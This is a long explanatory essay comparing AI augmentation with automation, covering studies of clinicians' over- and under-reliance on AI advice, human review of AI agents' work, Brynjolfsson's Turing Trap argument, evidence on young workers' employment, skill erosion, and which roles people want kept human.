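The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong. A referee raised this objection to an early version of the 2024 review, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. People insist on human involvement in high-stakes work, the referee argued, because they worry about rare but serious errors, which an average doesn't capture. Suppose a service considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, and the errors a radiologist catches are all missed cancers while those she introduces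 are all unnecessary recalls. If the AI is 99% accurate, she only needs to catch its errors at about twice the rate at which she overrides its correct answers.

Few of the women screened have cancer, so software that cleared everybody would be highly accurate but miss every cancer. A screening service would therefore need to calculate *c* and *w* separately for women with and without cancer.

The referee's argument is a good reason to measure costs as well as accuracy, but it justifies keeping a person involved only if that person catches the serious errors.

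### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, which makes *c* low, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, which makes *w* high. They need different remedies, and a warning that makes people more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but worsen under-reliance.

Strong experimental evidence shows that radiologists can over-rely on software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

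In the formula, the experienced readers have a *c* of 0.455 and a *w* of 0.177. Copying every one of the last 40 suggestions would give 70% accuracy, because 70% of them were correct. The experienced readers' joint accuracy would be about 71%, and the inexperienced readers' about 62%. Experience clearly reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. A real product would probably be wrong less often, and readers might treat it differently.

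Training doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They could consult ChatGPT or ignore it, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases.

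The kidney specialists had the opposite problem and often failed to use GPT-5's correct suggestions. They made a diagnosis before they saw each suggestion, and they changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where their first answer was wrong. They corrected 85 of these and were still wrong in the other 93. Even if GPT-5 was also right in all 69 cases that the doctors first got right, *w* would be 93 out of 247, or 38%. With *w* that high, they could not have matched GPT-5's own score even by catching all of its errors.

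How much people rely on AI seems to depend a good deal on how a designer presents it. In the mammogram study, readers came to trust the AI before they encountered planted errors, while in the kidney trial, doctors were asked to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Because of this difference, the studies don't show that mammogram readers trust AI more than kidney doctors do.

### Explanations, confidence displays and the order of judgement

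The evidence that explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad is weaker than one might expect. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but the review can't establish that they caused it.

One possible reason is that people rarely get a chance to learn which explanations to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Synergy averaged −0.31 where people received explanations without this feedback and 0.30 where they received both, but the second average is based on only 24 effect sizes and its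 interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the idea is promising but unproven. Such feedback would also be hard to provide in screening, where a radiologist may not learn for years that a woman she cleared had cancer.

The form of the explanation can matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, some a list of five possible diagnoses, and some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the last group was clearly more accurate than radiologists working without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, while those who saw the list followed its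 first suggestion at least 63% of the time. A list of five may look complete, which could discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

However, radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis also followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did little to improve *c*. GPT-4's advice was also more accurate with reasoning (80%) than without (75%), which may explain part of the benefit. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although this restriction also removed cases where reasoning could have helped most.

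GPT-4 alone still beat every group, even though the radiologists who saw its reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one in a yes-or-no decision, but in an open diagnosis the doctor still has to find it. By the formula, these radiologists corrected at most about 37% of GPT-4's errors, because they would have beaten it if they had corrected more.

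Confidence displays have some recent support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark results and, for each piece of advice, a score and a traffic-light colour produced by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the advice. But half the advice was wrong, so the trial mostly rewarded suspicion. If the software were right 99% of the time, a traffic light that sometimes turned red for good advice could do more harm through *w* than good through *c*.

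Another common proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice, so they can compare it with their own view. This should raise *c*, but it may also raise *w* if people become attached to their first answer. The kidney trial fits both predictions, though it had no group that saw the advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, which compared the two orders, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not significant. Designers therefore can't assume that asking doctors to judge first will improve accuracy, although it would leave a record of what the doctors thought before the AI influenced them.

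### Sending only some cases to a person

All these methods ask one person to check every case. In learning to defer, developers instead train a system to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. The person can't overrule the system's correct answers in cases she never sees, which makes synergy easier to reach when the system is very accurate.

Suppose the software in the earlier example, which gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, hands the 100 it finds hardest to a radiologist. The software would have got 60 of these right, but she gets 75. The total rises to 915, although her accuracy on those scans is well below 90%. If she got only 55 right, the total would fall to 895. Deferral therefore raises the total only if the person is more accurate than the software on the cases it hands over, not just on average.

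The main weakness is that software can be confidently wrong. If it mistakes a cancer for healthy tissue and scores the scan as clear-cut, it won't refer the scan to a radiologist. The Danish workflow described earlier has this weakness, because no radiologist looks at the lowest-scoring scans.

People do seem to add something to such a system. In the AI safety study, people's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two different models' errors were with each other (0.60), so a person's second opinion was more useful than another model's. But the study's attempts to route each question to the better judge brought little benefit overall. The 2026 review found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. Dividing the work has real potential, but researchers don't yet have a dependable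 way to realize it.

### When a human sign-off adds no judgement

A person who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so joint accuracy is the same as the software's. Her signature may give a patient someone to complain to, but it doesn't improve the decision. She can also appear busy and add nothing if she overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate, because her overrides then carry no information about the case. With software that is right 90% of the time, overriding a random 5% of its answers would reduce accuracy to 86%.

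People can approve work without really reviewing it, and without realizing it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, where human review was most needed, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

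The problem can get worse when the AI performs well. In interviews before the experiment, one user of AI told the researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Paying less attention can be a sensible way to save effort on unimportant work, but it's more worrying when the user's approval is supposed to protect somebody else.

A better display may not make people more accurate when they check an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If a manager had asked them, they would probably have said the interface helped.

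Some reviewers redo the AI's work themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading all the tests themselves. This involves real judgement, but it saves no work, and an employer who had cut staff expecting savings would soon press reviewers to go faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review turns into rubber-stamping when people have too many cases to get through. It recommends managing workloads, requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree.

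A high approval rate doesn't prove that someone is approving answers without checking them. If software is 99% accurate, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its answers, and someone who never looks will approve 100%. A screening service could tell these reviewers apart by mixing in past scans whose outcome it knows, including some that the software got wrong, and counting how many errors the reader catches. It would also have to count the correct answers she overrides, since a reader who knew about the test might reject more answers.

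Much less is known about how well people review AI in their ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most of the experiments use artificial checking tasks and much of the other writing on oversight is conceptual. Participants in an experiment usually know they are being studied, and may encounter errors far more often than they would at work. A radiologist whose software makes one error in a hundred scans, and who has a full list of patients waiting, could do considerably worse than these studies suggest. But context that the experiments leave out, such as earlier scans and colleagues to consult, could help her do better.

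## The case for preferring augmentation, and the objections

Accuracy is only one reason to prefer augmentation. The main economic argument is that software could do most jobs well and still leave people worse off, if they live on wages and nobody needs to hire them.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that too much effort goes into machines that imitate people. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

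1. When machines are close substitutes for workers, the workers lose bargaining power, both over pay and in politics.
2. Machines that help people do new things create more value than machines that copy what people already do.
3. Developers, businesses and governments have stronger incentives to automate than is good for society.
4. Developers and governments should therefore shift towards augmentation.

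The trap is a society in which most people have no economic power and therefore can't change the rules that keep them powerless. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely. But he worries that the people in control might later change their minds, and that those living on payments from that wealth couldn't threaten to stop working. He compares this to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners didn't.

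Much of a worker's bargaining power comes from knowledge that an employer can't take from her. When a radiologist resigns, her ability to spot faint shadows goes with her, so the hospital has a reason to keep her content. Once software can do this equally well, its owner can sell it to every hospital at once.

But being needed doesn't guarantee power. Medieval lords couldn't farm without serfs, yet serfs had little power. People can also have political power without being needed for their work. Retired people do no paid work, but they vote, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Brynjolfsson could answer that these protections date from a time when most adults had economic power, and might not last if they lose it. That fear is reasonable, but it makes the first premise a claim about political risk rather than an economic law.

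To support the second premise, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and treated the sick with incense, and their health and living standards would have been far below modern levels. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

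This thought experiment assumes that the machines do only what Greeks already did. Machines that could also do research might have invented the medicines too. This objection is stronger now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own research and development, under human supervision. The effects of the two kinds of technology are also hard to separate historically. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, but over the same period machines took over much of spinning and farming, which freed people for the new occupations. New goods clearly matter more than cheap pots, but it's less clear that augmentation produced all of them.

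### Why businesses might automate too much

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and executives, among others, find automation too attractive. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the tasks are possible and useful. Executives can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the process, and labour is usually their largest cost. He argues that automating an existing process often misses the larger opportunity. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

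Governments add to the imbalance through tax. In 2021, the top American federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but it collects payroll and income taxes only from the first and its employees. The 37% and 20% rates overstate the gap, because companies also pay tax on their profits before shareholders pay tax on their gains, but payroll tax is still an extra cost of employing people.

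A strong incentive to automate is a market failure only if the company ignores costs that fall on others. Brynjolfsson names some, including the damage that lost jobs do to families and towns. Suppose software saves a company $50,000 a year by removing a job, but the loss of that job costs other people $70,000. Society as a whole loses $20,000. If customers also save $30,000 through lower prices, society gains $10,000. Brynjolfsson doesn't estimate these amounts, so he makes excessive automation plausible without showing how common it is.

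Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the incentives of developers and the firms that buy from them, and add two causes. One is path dependence, where earlier choices make it easier to continue in the same direction. A company that has built its data, tools and staff around automation may find another automated product cheaper than a collaborative one. The other is ideology. They argue that computer scientists treat machines that exceed all human capabilities as their field's highest goal.

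Their nine policy directions include changing the tax code, investing in pro-worker AI for health care and education, and protecting workers' expertise through intellectual property law. With a tax change, no official would have to decide which products augment people, which Brynjolfsson doubts anyone can do in advance. But it would reward a hospital for keeping a reader whose overrides make decisions worse. Public investment could favour tools that demonstrably help, but officials would have to choose them. Property rights might let radiologists charge for the marked scans that developers use to train software, though this would do little for someone who hopes to become a radiologist.

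### What has happened to young workers

If AI harms workers by closely substituting for them, employment should suffer most where AI automates their work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

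They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

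The shortfall came from reduced hiring, not from young workers leaving the most exposed jobs at a higher rate than before. Other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young people for exposed jobs in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations to separate automating from augmenting uses. For each occupation, they calculated the share of related conversations in each category. They estimated how employment growth varied with each share, holding the other share and total usage constant. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, an automation share one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The augmentation share was not significantly related to growth in that age group. Among workers aged 41 to 49, a higher augmentation share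 was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher. Newer Claude data gave a similar result.

This is the most direct evidence that automation and augmentation affect jobs differently. However, it relies on labels that can count a conversation as augmentation even when Claude in effect made the decision. It also supports the claim that automation harms beginners more strongly than the claim that augmentation helps them, since the gains went to older workers.

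The pay figures don't yet support the premise about bargaining power. If workers exposed to AI had lost much of it, their pay should have fallen behind that of less exposed workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. The loss may be hidden or still to come, because employers are slow to cut wages and the figures leave out bonuses and shares. For now, the harm appears to fall on people trying to get a job rather than on those who have one.

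### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and several other things changed around the time AI arrived. They use regressions to show how much each rival explanation matters, comparing the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations at firms present since 2018.

| Characteristic of the occupation taken into account | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed against least exposed |
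|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, not statistically significant |

Taking education into account changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. Taking education into account would then remove part of AI's effect.

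The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic but have fallen behind by about 30 points since mid-2020. A return to normal explains about 13 of those points, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below where they stood in 2018 and 2019.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the view that AI is to blame. One alternative explanation is that American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which could have made companies cautious about hiring. The table gives this explanation little support, although the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

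Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It can make beginners harder to supervise and slow their learning, so employers may prefer experienced staff. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Occupations more exposed to AI also tended to be more suitable for remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When the two factors were analysed separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were analysed together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

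The timing also favours remote work over AI as the explanation. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But he suggests that remote work also prepared the way for AI, by breaking junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could handle.

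Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. The disagreement, which is still unresolved, may therefore come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and adverts.

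Some studies find no statistically significant harm. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared occupations before and after ChatGPT. Where predicted AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher, job adverts fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, which was not statistically significant, and they could rule out a relative fall of more than about 8%. They also found no significant rise in the share of workers who became unemployed each month, and could rule out an increase of more than 0.37 percentage points. These results exclude a collapse but not a serious problem, because only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a month, and an increase of 0.37 points would mean a third more people losing their jobs.

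Hartley and colleagues got a different result with Anthropic's measure of exposure, which is based largely on actual use. Adverts fell by a statistically significant 11% for the same difference in predicted adoption. The researchers distrust this result because companies may adopt AI most eagerly where they are already cutting costs.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, report that occupations where AI is highly applicable gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. This study and that of Hartley and colleagues contradict the finding about young workers less than they may seem to, because both group workers of all ages together. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring could barely change the average. The advert data also end in February 2025, and the gap for young workers has widened since.

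Payroll records have limits too. They show that a firm employed fewer young programmers, but not whether it used AI or why it didn't hire. A programmer it turned away may have joined a small start-up outside the sample, in which case the economy lost no job. ADP's sample has relatively few small firms, and a national survey found a gap of 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

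Job adverts are a less direct measure of employment, because an employer can advertise a post it never fills and AI makes adverts easier to write. Neither source shows whether the people still employed exercise more or less judgement than before.

### Whether augmentation wears away skill

Augmentation depends on human judgement, and people may lose judgement they no longer exercise. The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma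 in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

That fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean that doctors find no adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But the study wasn't randomized. Once AI was available, doctors might have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for ordinary colonoscopy. The two periods also fell in different seasons, and the study covered only three months before and three months after the AI's introduction, in one country. The result justifies further research, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

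Even if the loss is real, AI could still help patients overall. Randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review. Suppose AI raises detection by 6 points when it is on, but introducing it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. A hospital that uses it for 80% of procedures would gain 3.6 points on average, while one that uses it for 40% would lose 1.2, so a partial introduction could be worse than none.

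Averages also don't capture the effect on oversight. A doctor who has lost some of her skill will probably catch fewer of the AI's errors. A hospital might keep her in the role to check the AI while using it gradually makes her worse at checking it.

Beginners have less skill to lose, but using AI might keep them from acquiring it. Shen and Tamkin examine this possibility for programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). There is a little evidence that AI can instead help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Still, software that points out growths a trainee has missed might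 teach her to spot them herself.

Skill loss alone isn't a reason to favour replacement, because people whose role has gone get no practice at all. Skill loss matters most where someone must take over when the software fails. A screening service could protect against it by having radiologists read some scans without the software's marks, though they would read those scans more slowly and perhaps make a few more errors.

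Individual practice won't help if employers stop hiring beginners, because early-career jobs are the main way people build skill, as Lambert and Schindler note. Brynjolfsson points out that a company that pays to train someone may lose her to a competitor, so each company has a reason to leave training to others.

### The case for replacement

The bargaining power argument is mainly about workers, but patients and customers have interests too. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that driving a car, managing investments and measuring blood glucose once took considerable expertise, which put them out of many people's reach. Automation made them cheap and widely available. People with diabetes would have gained little from a rule that let only technicians test glucose.

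Replacement could do most good where experts are scarcest, because software doesn't have to match a radiologist's accuracy to help when the alternative is no reading at all. Suppose 100 women in a region have breast cancers that screening could find, but there are only enough radiologists to screen half the women. If the radiologists catch 80% of the cancers among the women they screen, they find 40. Software reading alone might catch only 70%, but it would find 70 cancers if it read every woman's scan. The women it recalled would still need doctors for further tests, so software couldn't remove the shortage entirely.

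Some work is also bad for the people who do it. Brynjolfsson accepts that dangerous, dull and dirty tasks are often the first to be automated. A better metal detector augments someone clearing a minefield, but a robot would get her out of it. The case for replacing people is weaker for tedious work than for dangerous work, because a dull job may be somebody's only income. An employer can often automate the tedious tasks and keep the role.

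Augmentation is hardest to defend when the AI decides better alone than with a person. In the kidney trial, participants who used GPT-5 but gave the final answer themselves did worse than GPT-5 alone, by a margin of about 200 correct diagnoses in every 1,000 similar cases. If the same gap appeared in a clinic, it would be hard to justify to patients as a way to protect their doctors' bargaining power.

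Acemoglu and colleagues answer that a collaborator, unlike an automated system, doesn't have to be nearly flawless. A builder can use a laser level that is sometimes wrong, but nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers. This is only partly convincing. Radiologists miss cancers too, so an automated system should be compared with them rather than with perfection. And unlike a laser level, an AI adviser can offer a diagnosis, which is safe only if people can tell when it's wrong. The radiologists who followed planted errors in mammograms often couldn't.

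Their answer is stronger where the same mistake could be repeated in many places. If a thousand hospitals relied on the same software without radiologists reading the images, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, while a thousand radiologists would make different mistakes. A service could reduce that risk by checking a sample of decisions, without involving a person in every one.

Brynjolfsson's argument also concerns the total effect of many decisions. Millions of choices like a hospital's decision to replace a reader might together hand political power to software owners, even if each one helped the people it served. The alternative is to allow replacement and share the gains through taxes and public services. Whether that is better depends largely on how far one trusts governments to keep sharing the gains once most voters are no longer needed at work. Brynjolfsson is sceptical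 that they would, and his free trade example gives some support to that view.

### Is augmentation only a stage?

One objection to preferring augmentation is that it may not last. A person who improves on the software's decisions today may no longer be able to as the software gets better. Working with it could even speed up her replacement, because her corrections could become training data. Hartley and colleagues note concerns that companies are already asking workers to train their replacements.

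One reply is that jobs contain much more than the tasks AI does well. Brynjolfsson observes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist but is not very good at the other 26 tasks in an official description of the job, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues analysed 950 occupations in 2018 and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That analysis predates today's generative models. An employer also doesn't need software that does all 27 tasks in order to reduce staff. If it does the most time-consuming ones, four people might be able to do the work that remains for ten radiologists.

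Another reply is that people will move on to new tasks, as they did when jet engines made each pilot more productive and demand for flights created more jobs for pilots. Brynjolfsson himself warns that what happened in the past may not happen again. New tasks will support human employment only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI, or if customers want a person to do them. Moving to new tasks might no longer protect jobs if AI learns new work as quickly as people can retrain.

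Augmentation may be worth having even if it is temporary. Licklider defended the partnership between people and computers on those terms, and his middle guess of 15 years would cover a large part of a career. In Brynjolfsson's view, the delay also has political value, because people whom employers still need can demand a share of ownership or stronger social insurance, which they might not win later. Someone who expects replacement could therefore support augmentation for now, provided that people use the time to secure those protections. During the delay, however, patients whom software alone could already serve better would receive worse care.

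## Which roles people want kept human, and why

People may object to AI replacing a role even when the results would improve and nobody would lose income. A defendant might still want a human judge even after hearing that software passes fairer sentences. Accuracy figures and wage data can't settle this objection, because it is about what the role involves besides its tasks.

### What a role holds beyond its tasks

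Some roles come with answerability, meaning a particular person has to explain a decision and can face blame or punishment if it was wrong. Some depend on a relationship, as when a patient returns to a doctor who knows her. Many allow discretion, which is permission to depart from a rule when following it would be unfair or pointless. A few carry standing, the right to judge or command another person. Standing is separate from expertise, so a law professor who may understand sentencing better than a magistrate still can't send anyone to prison.

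Parts of the same service can involve these elements to very different degrees. A radiologist seldom meets the women whose mammograms she reads, so she has hardly any relationship with them, but she does answer for a missed cancer. The clinician who explains a recall to a worried woman has much more of a relationship with her and much less to answer for. A service could therefore replace the radiologist with AI and lose little of the relationship, as long as it kept a clinician for that conversation and settled who would answer for mistakes.

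In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge behaviour by what a relationship is for. They identify four functions a relationship can serve. In care, one person helps another because she needs it, without expecting anything specific in return. In a transaction, each side expects a fair exchange. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Relational norms are a society's expectations about which of these functions a particular relationship should or shouldn't serve. Most people expect a parent to provide care and a restaurant owner to trade fairly, so they judge a parent who leaves a child hungry much more harshly than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay.

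The same reasoning can apply to software. Earp and colleagues imagine a user telling a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replying that it can't discuss her personal life. This reply would look like a serious fault in a mental health app but could be a sensible limit in a maths tutor, because the two have different roles.

In earlier American surveys, relational norms predicted moral judgements about human relationships better than kinship or closeness did. Whether people will apply these norms to AI in the same way is still largely a matter of prediction. The model also describes what people expect, not whether those expectations are justified.

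### A judge, a therapist and a cashier

An AI system's criminal sentences might lack authority even if the system were more consistent than judges and never misread a file. Earp and colleagues discuss the view that authority over another person requires the capacity to take moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. On this view, the system would be like a child giving orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. Earp and colleagues leave the question open. A reasonable reply is that a legislature could make the system's sentences binding, as many have done with automatic speeding fines, and the authority would then come from the state.

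The loss of discretion is harder to repair. A judge who thinks the usual sentence would be absurd in the case before her can often depart from it and give her reasons. An AI system might recognise unusual cases too, including ones its developers never thought of. But if it made a bad exception, no person would have made that choice and be able to defend it. Yet discretion also lets two judges treat the same offence differently, which defendants have good reason to resent. Judges are also answerable only to a degree, since in many countries a defendant can appeal a wrong sentence but can't sue the judge over it. If software passed the first sentence, a right of appeal to a human court could preserve much of that protection.

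If AI replaced a therapist, the main loss would be the relationship. Earp and colleagues note that an AI system's caring behaviour depends on the company that provides it. When an update stopped Replika, a companion chatbot, from returning users' sexual advances, some users said the change had harmed them. A therapist may move away or retire, but no company can change her personality overnight. Her attention is also limited, so giving it to one patient may mean something that a system serving a million people at once can't offer.

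But therapists are paid too. Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone from providing care. Their example is a nurse who washes a patient because it is her job and would probably stop if the hospital stopped paying her. A patient who accepts this arrangement from a nurse or therapist has less reason to feel deceived by a paid AI service than someone who believes a chatbot is her friend. Some patients might prefer software because they are ashamed to tell a person what they have done, or because no therapist is available.

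To imagine an AI therapist doing every task well, we also have to decide what the tasks are. If patients recover partly because another person has understood them, software can't do that part, however good its replies, but perhaps it can if they only need to feel understood. Earp and colleagues cite studies in which people perceived AI as at least as empathetic as humans in some caring roles, which gives the second possibility some support.

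A cashier's relationship with customers is mostly a transaction, so a machine that charges the right price gives most customers nearly everything they came for. But a cashier can also let someone off a few pence, or chat to a pensioner who will speak to nobody else that day. A supermarket could preserve this by keeping one or two staffed tills. The cashier herself would probably lose the most, which is a reason to protect her income but doesn't show that selling groceries requires a human.

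### Performance or principle

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much opposition to AI would remain if it worked better. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the school's AI Institute, describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated samples from a list of 940 occupations. They rated each occupation twice, first based on AI's current abilities and then imagining AI that could outperform people at the job for less money. Someone who opposes automating a job at first but accepts it in the second case has a performance-based objection, while someone who still opposes it may have a principle-based one.

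An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a person objects on principle, because they may doubt that better AI is possible. Friis and Riley therefore developed a separate 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, which measures how strongly people feel that using AI in a job is inherently wrong, whatever its benefits.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with a better, cheaper version. Only 12% were morally off-limits, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). For the remaining 30% or so, people didn't support automation even with better AI, but didn't find it repugnant either. Most resistance therefore seems to depend on performance, although a role in a hospital or court may be one of the exceptions.

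The repugnance scores broadly match the three cases above. Marriage and family therapists scored 5.64, administrative law judges and similar officials 5.62, and file clerks 2.17. Cashiers fell into what Friis and Riley call a "latent zone", where people accept more automation than AI can currently deliver. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86.

Athletes scored 5.52, which the four elements of a role don't explain very well, since a sprinter doesn't look after her spectators or judge them. People watch a race to see what a human body can do, and a faster machine wouldn't show them that. In jobs like this, people want the human performance itself, and the same may be true of some art.

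People object far less to AI that assists workers than to AI that replaces them. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports 94% to 96% support for AI as an aid. It describes these figures as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of occupations, like the survey's other percentages. If so, people rejected AI assistance in at most 6% of occupations, which means they would accept it in at least half of the morally off-limits jobs. A family therapist who used AI to write up her notes might then face little opposition, even though people would strongly oppose an AI family therapist.

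The survey produced only about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 in total), so the small difference between therapists and administrative law judges isn't meaningful. Respondents also had to imagine an AI that was better at the job, and they may have disagreed about what "better" meant. Someone who thinks a priest must share his congregation's mortality can't easily imagine a better AI priest. Her objection would count as one of principle in the survey, though she might describe it as the AI being bad at the job.

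Public sympathy is also an unfair way to decide whose work to protect. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate number of White and female workers. A file clerk may need her wages as much as a therapist does, but she can expect less public support if her employer replaces her with AI.

### Five reasons people find a use unacceptable

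Repugnance scores show what people object to more clearly than they show why. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for the reasons by asking 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI, half of them personal and half by organisations. Each participant saw 12 uses, either all personal or all organisational. For each use, they ticked any descriptions that applied from a list of five: risky, creates benefit, dishonest, unnatural, and reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

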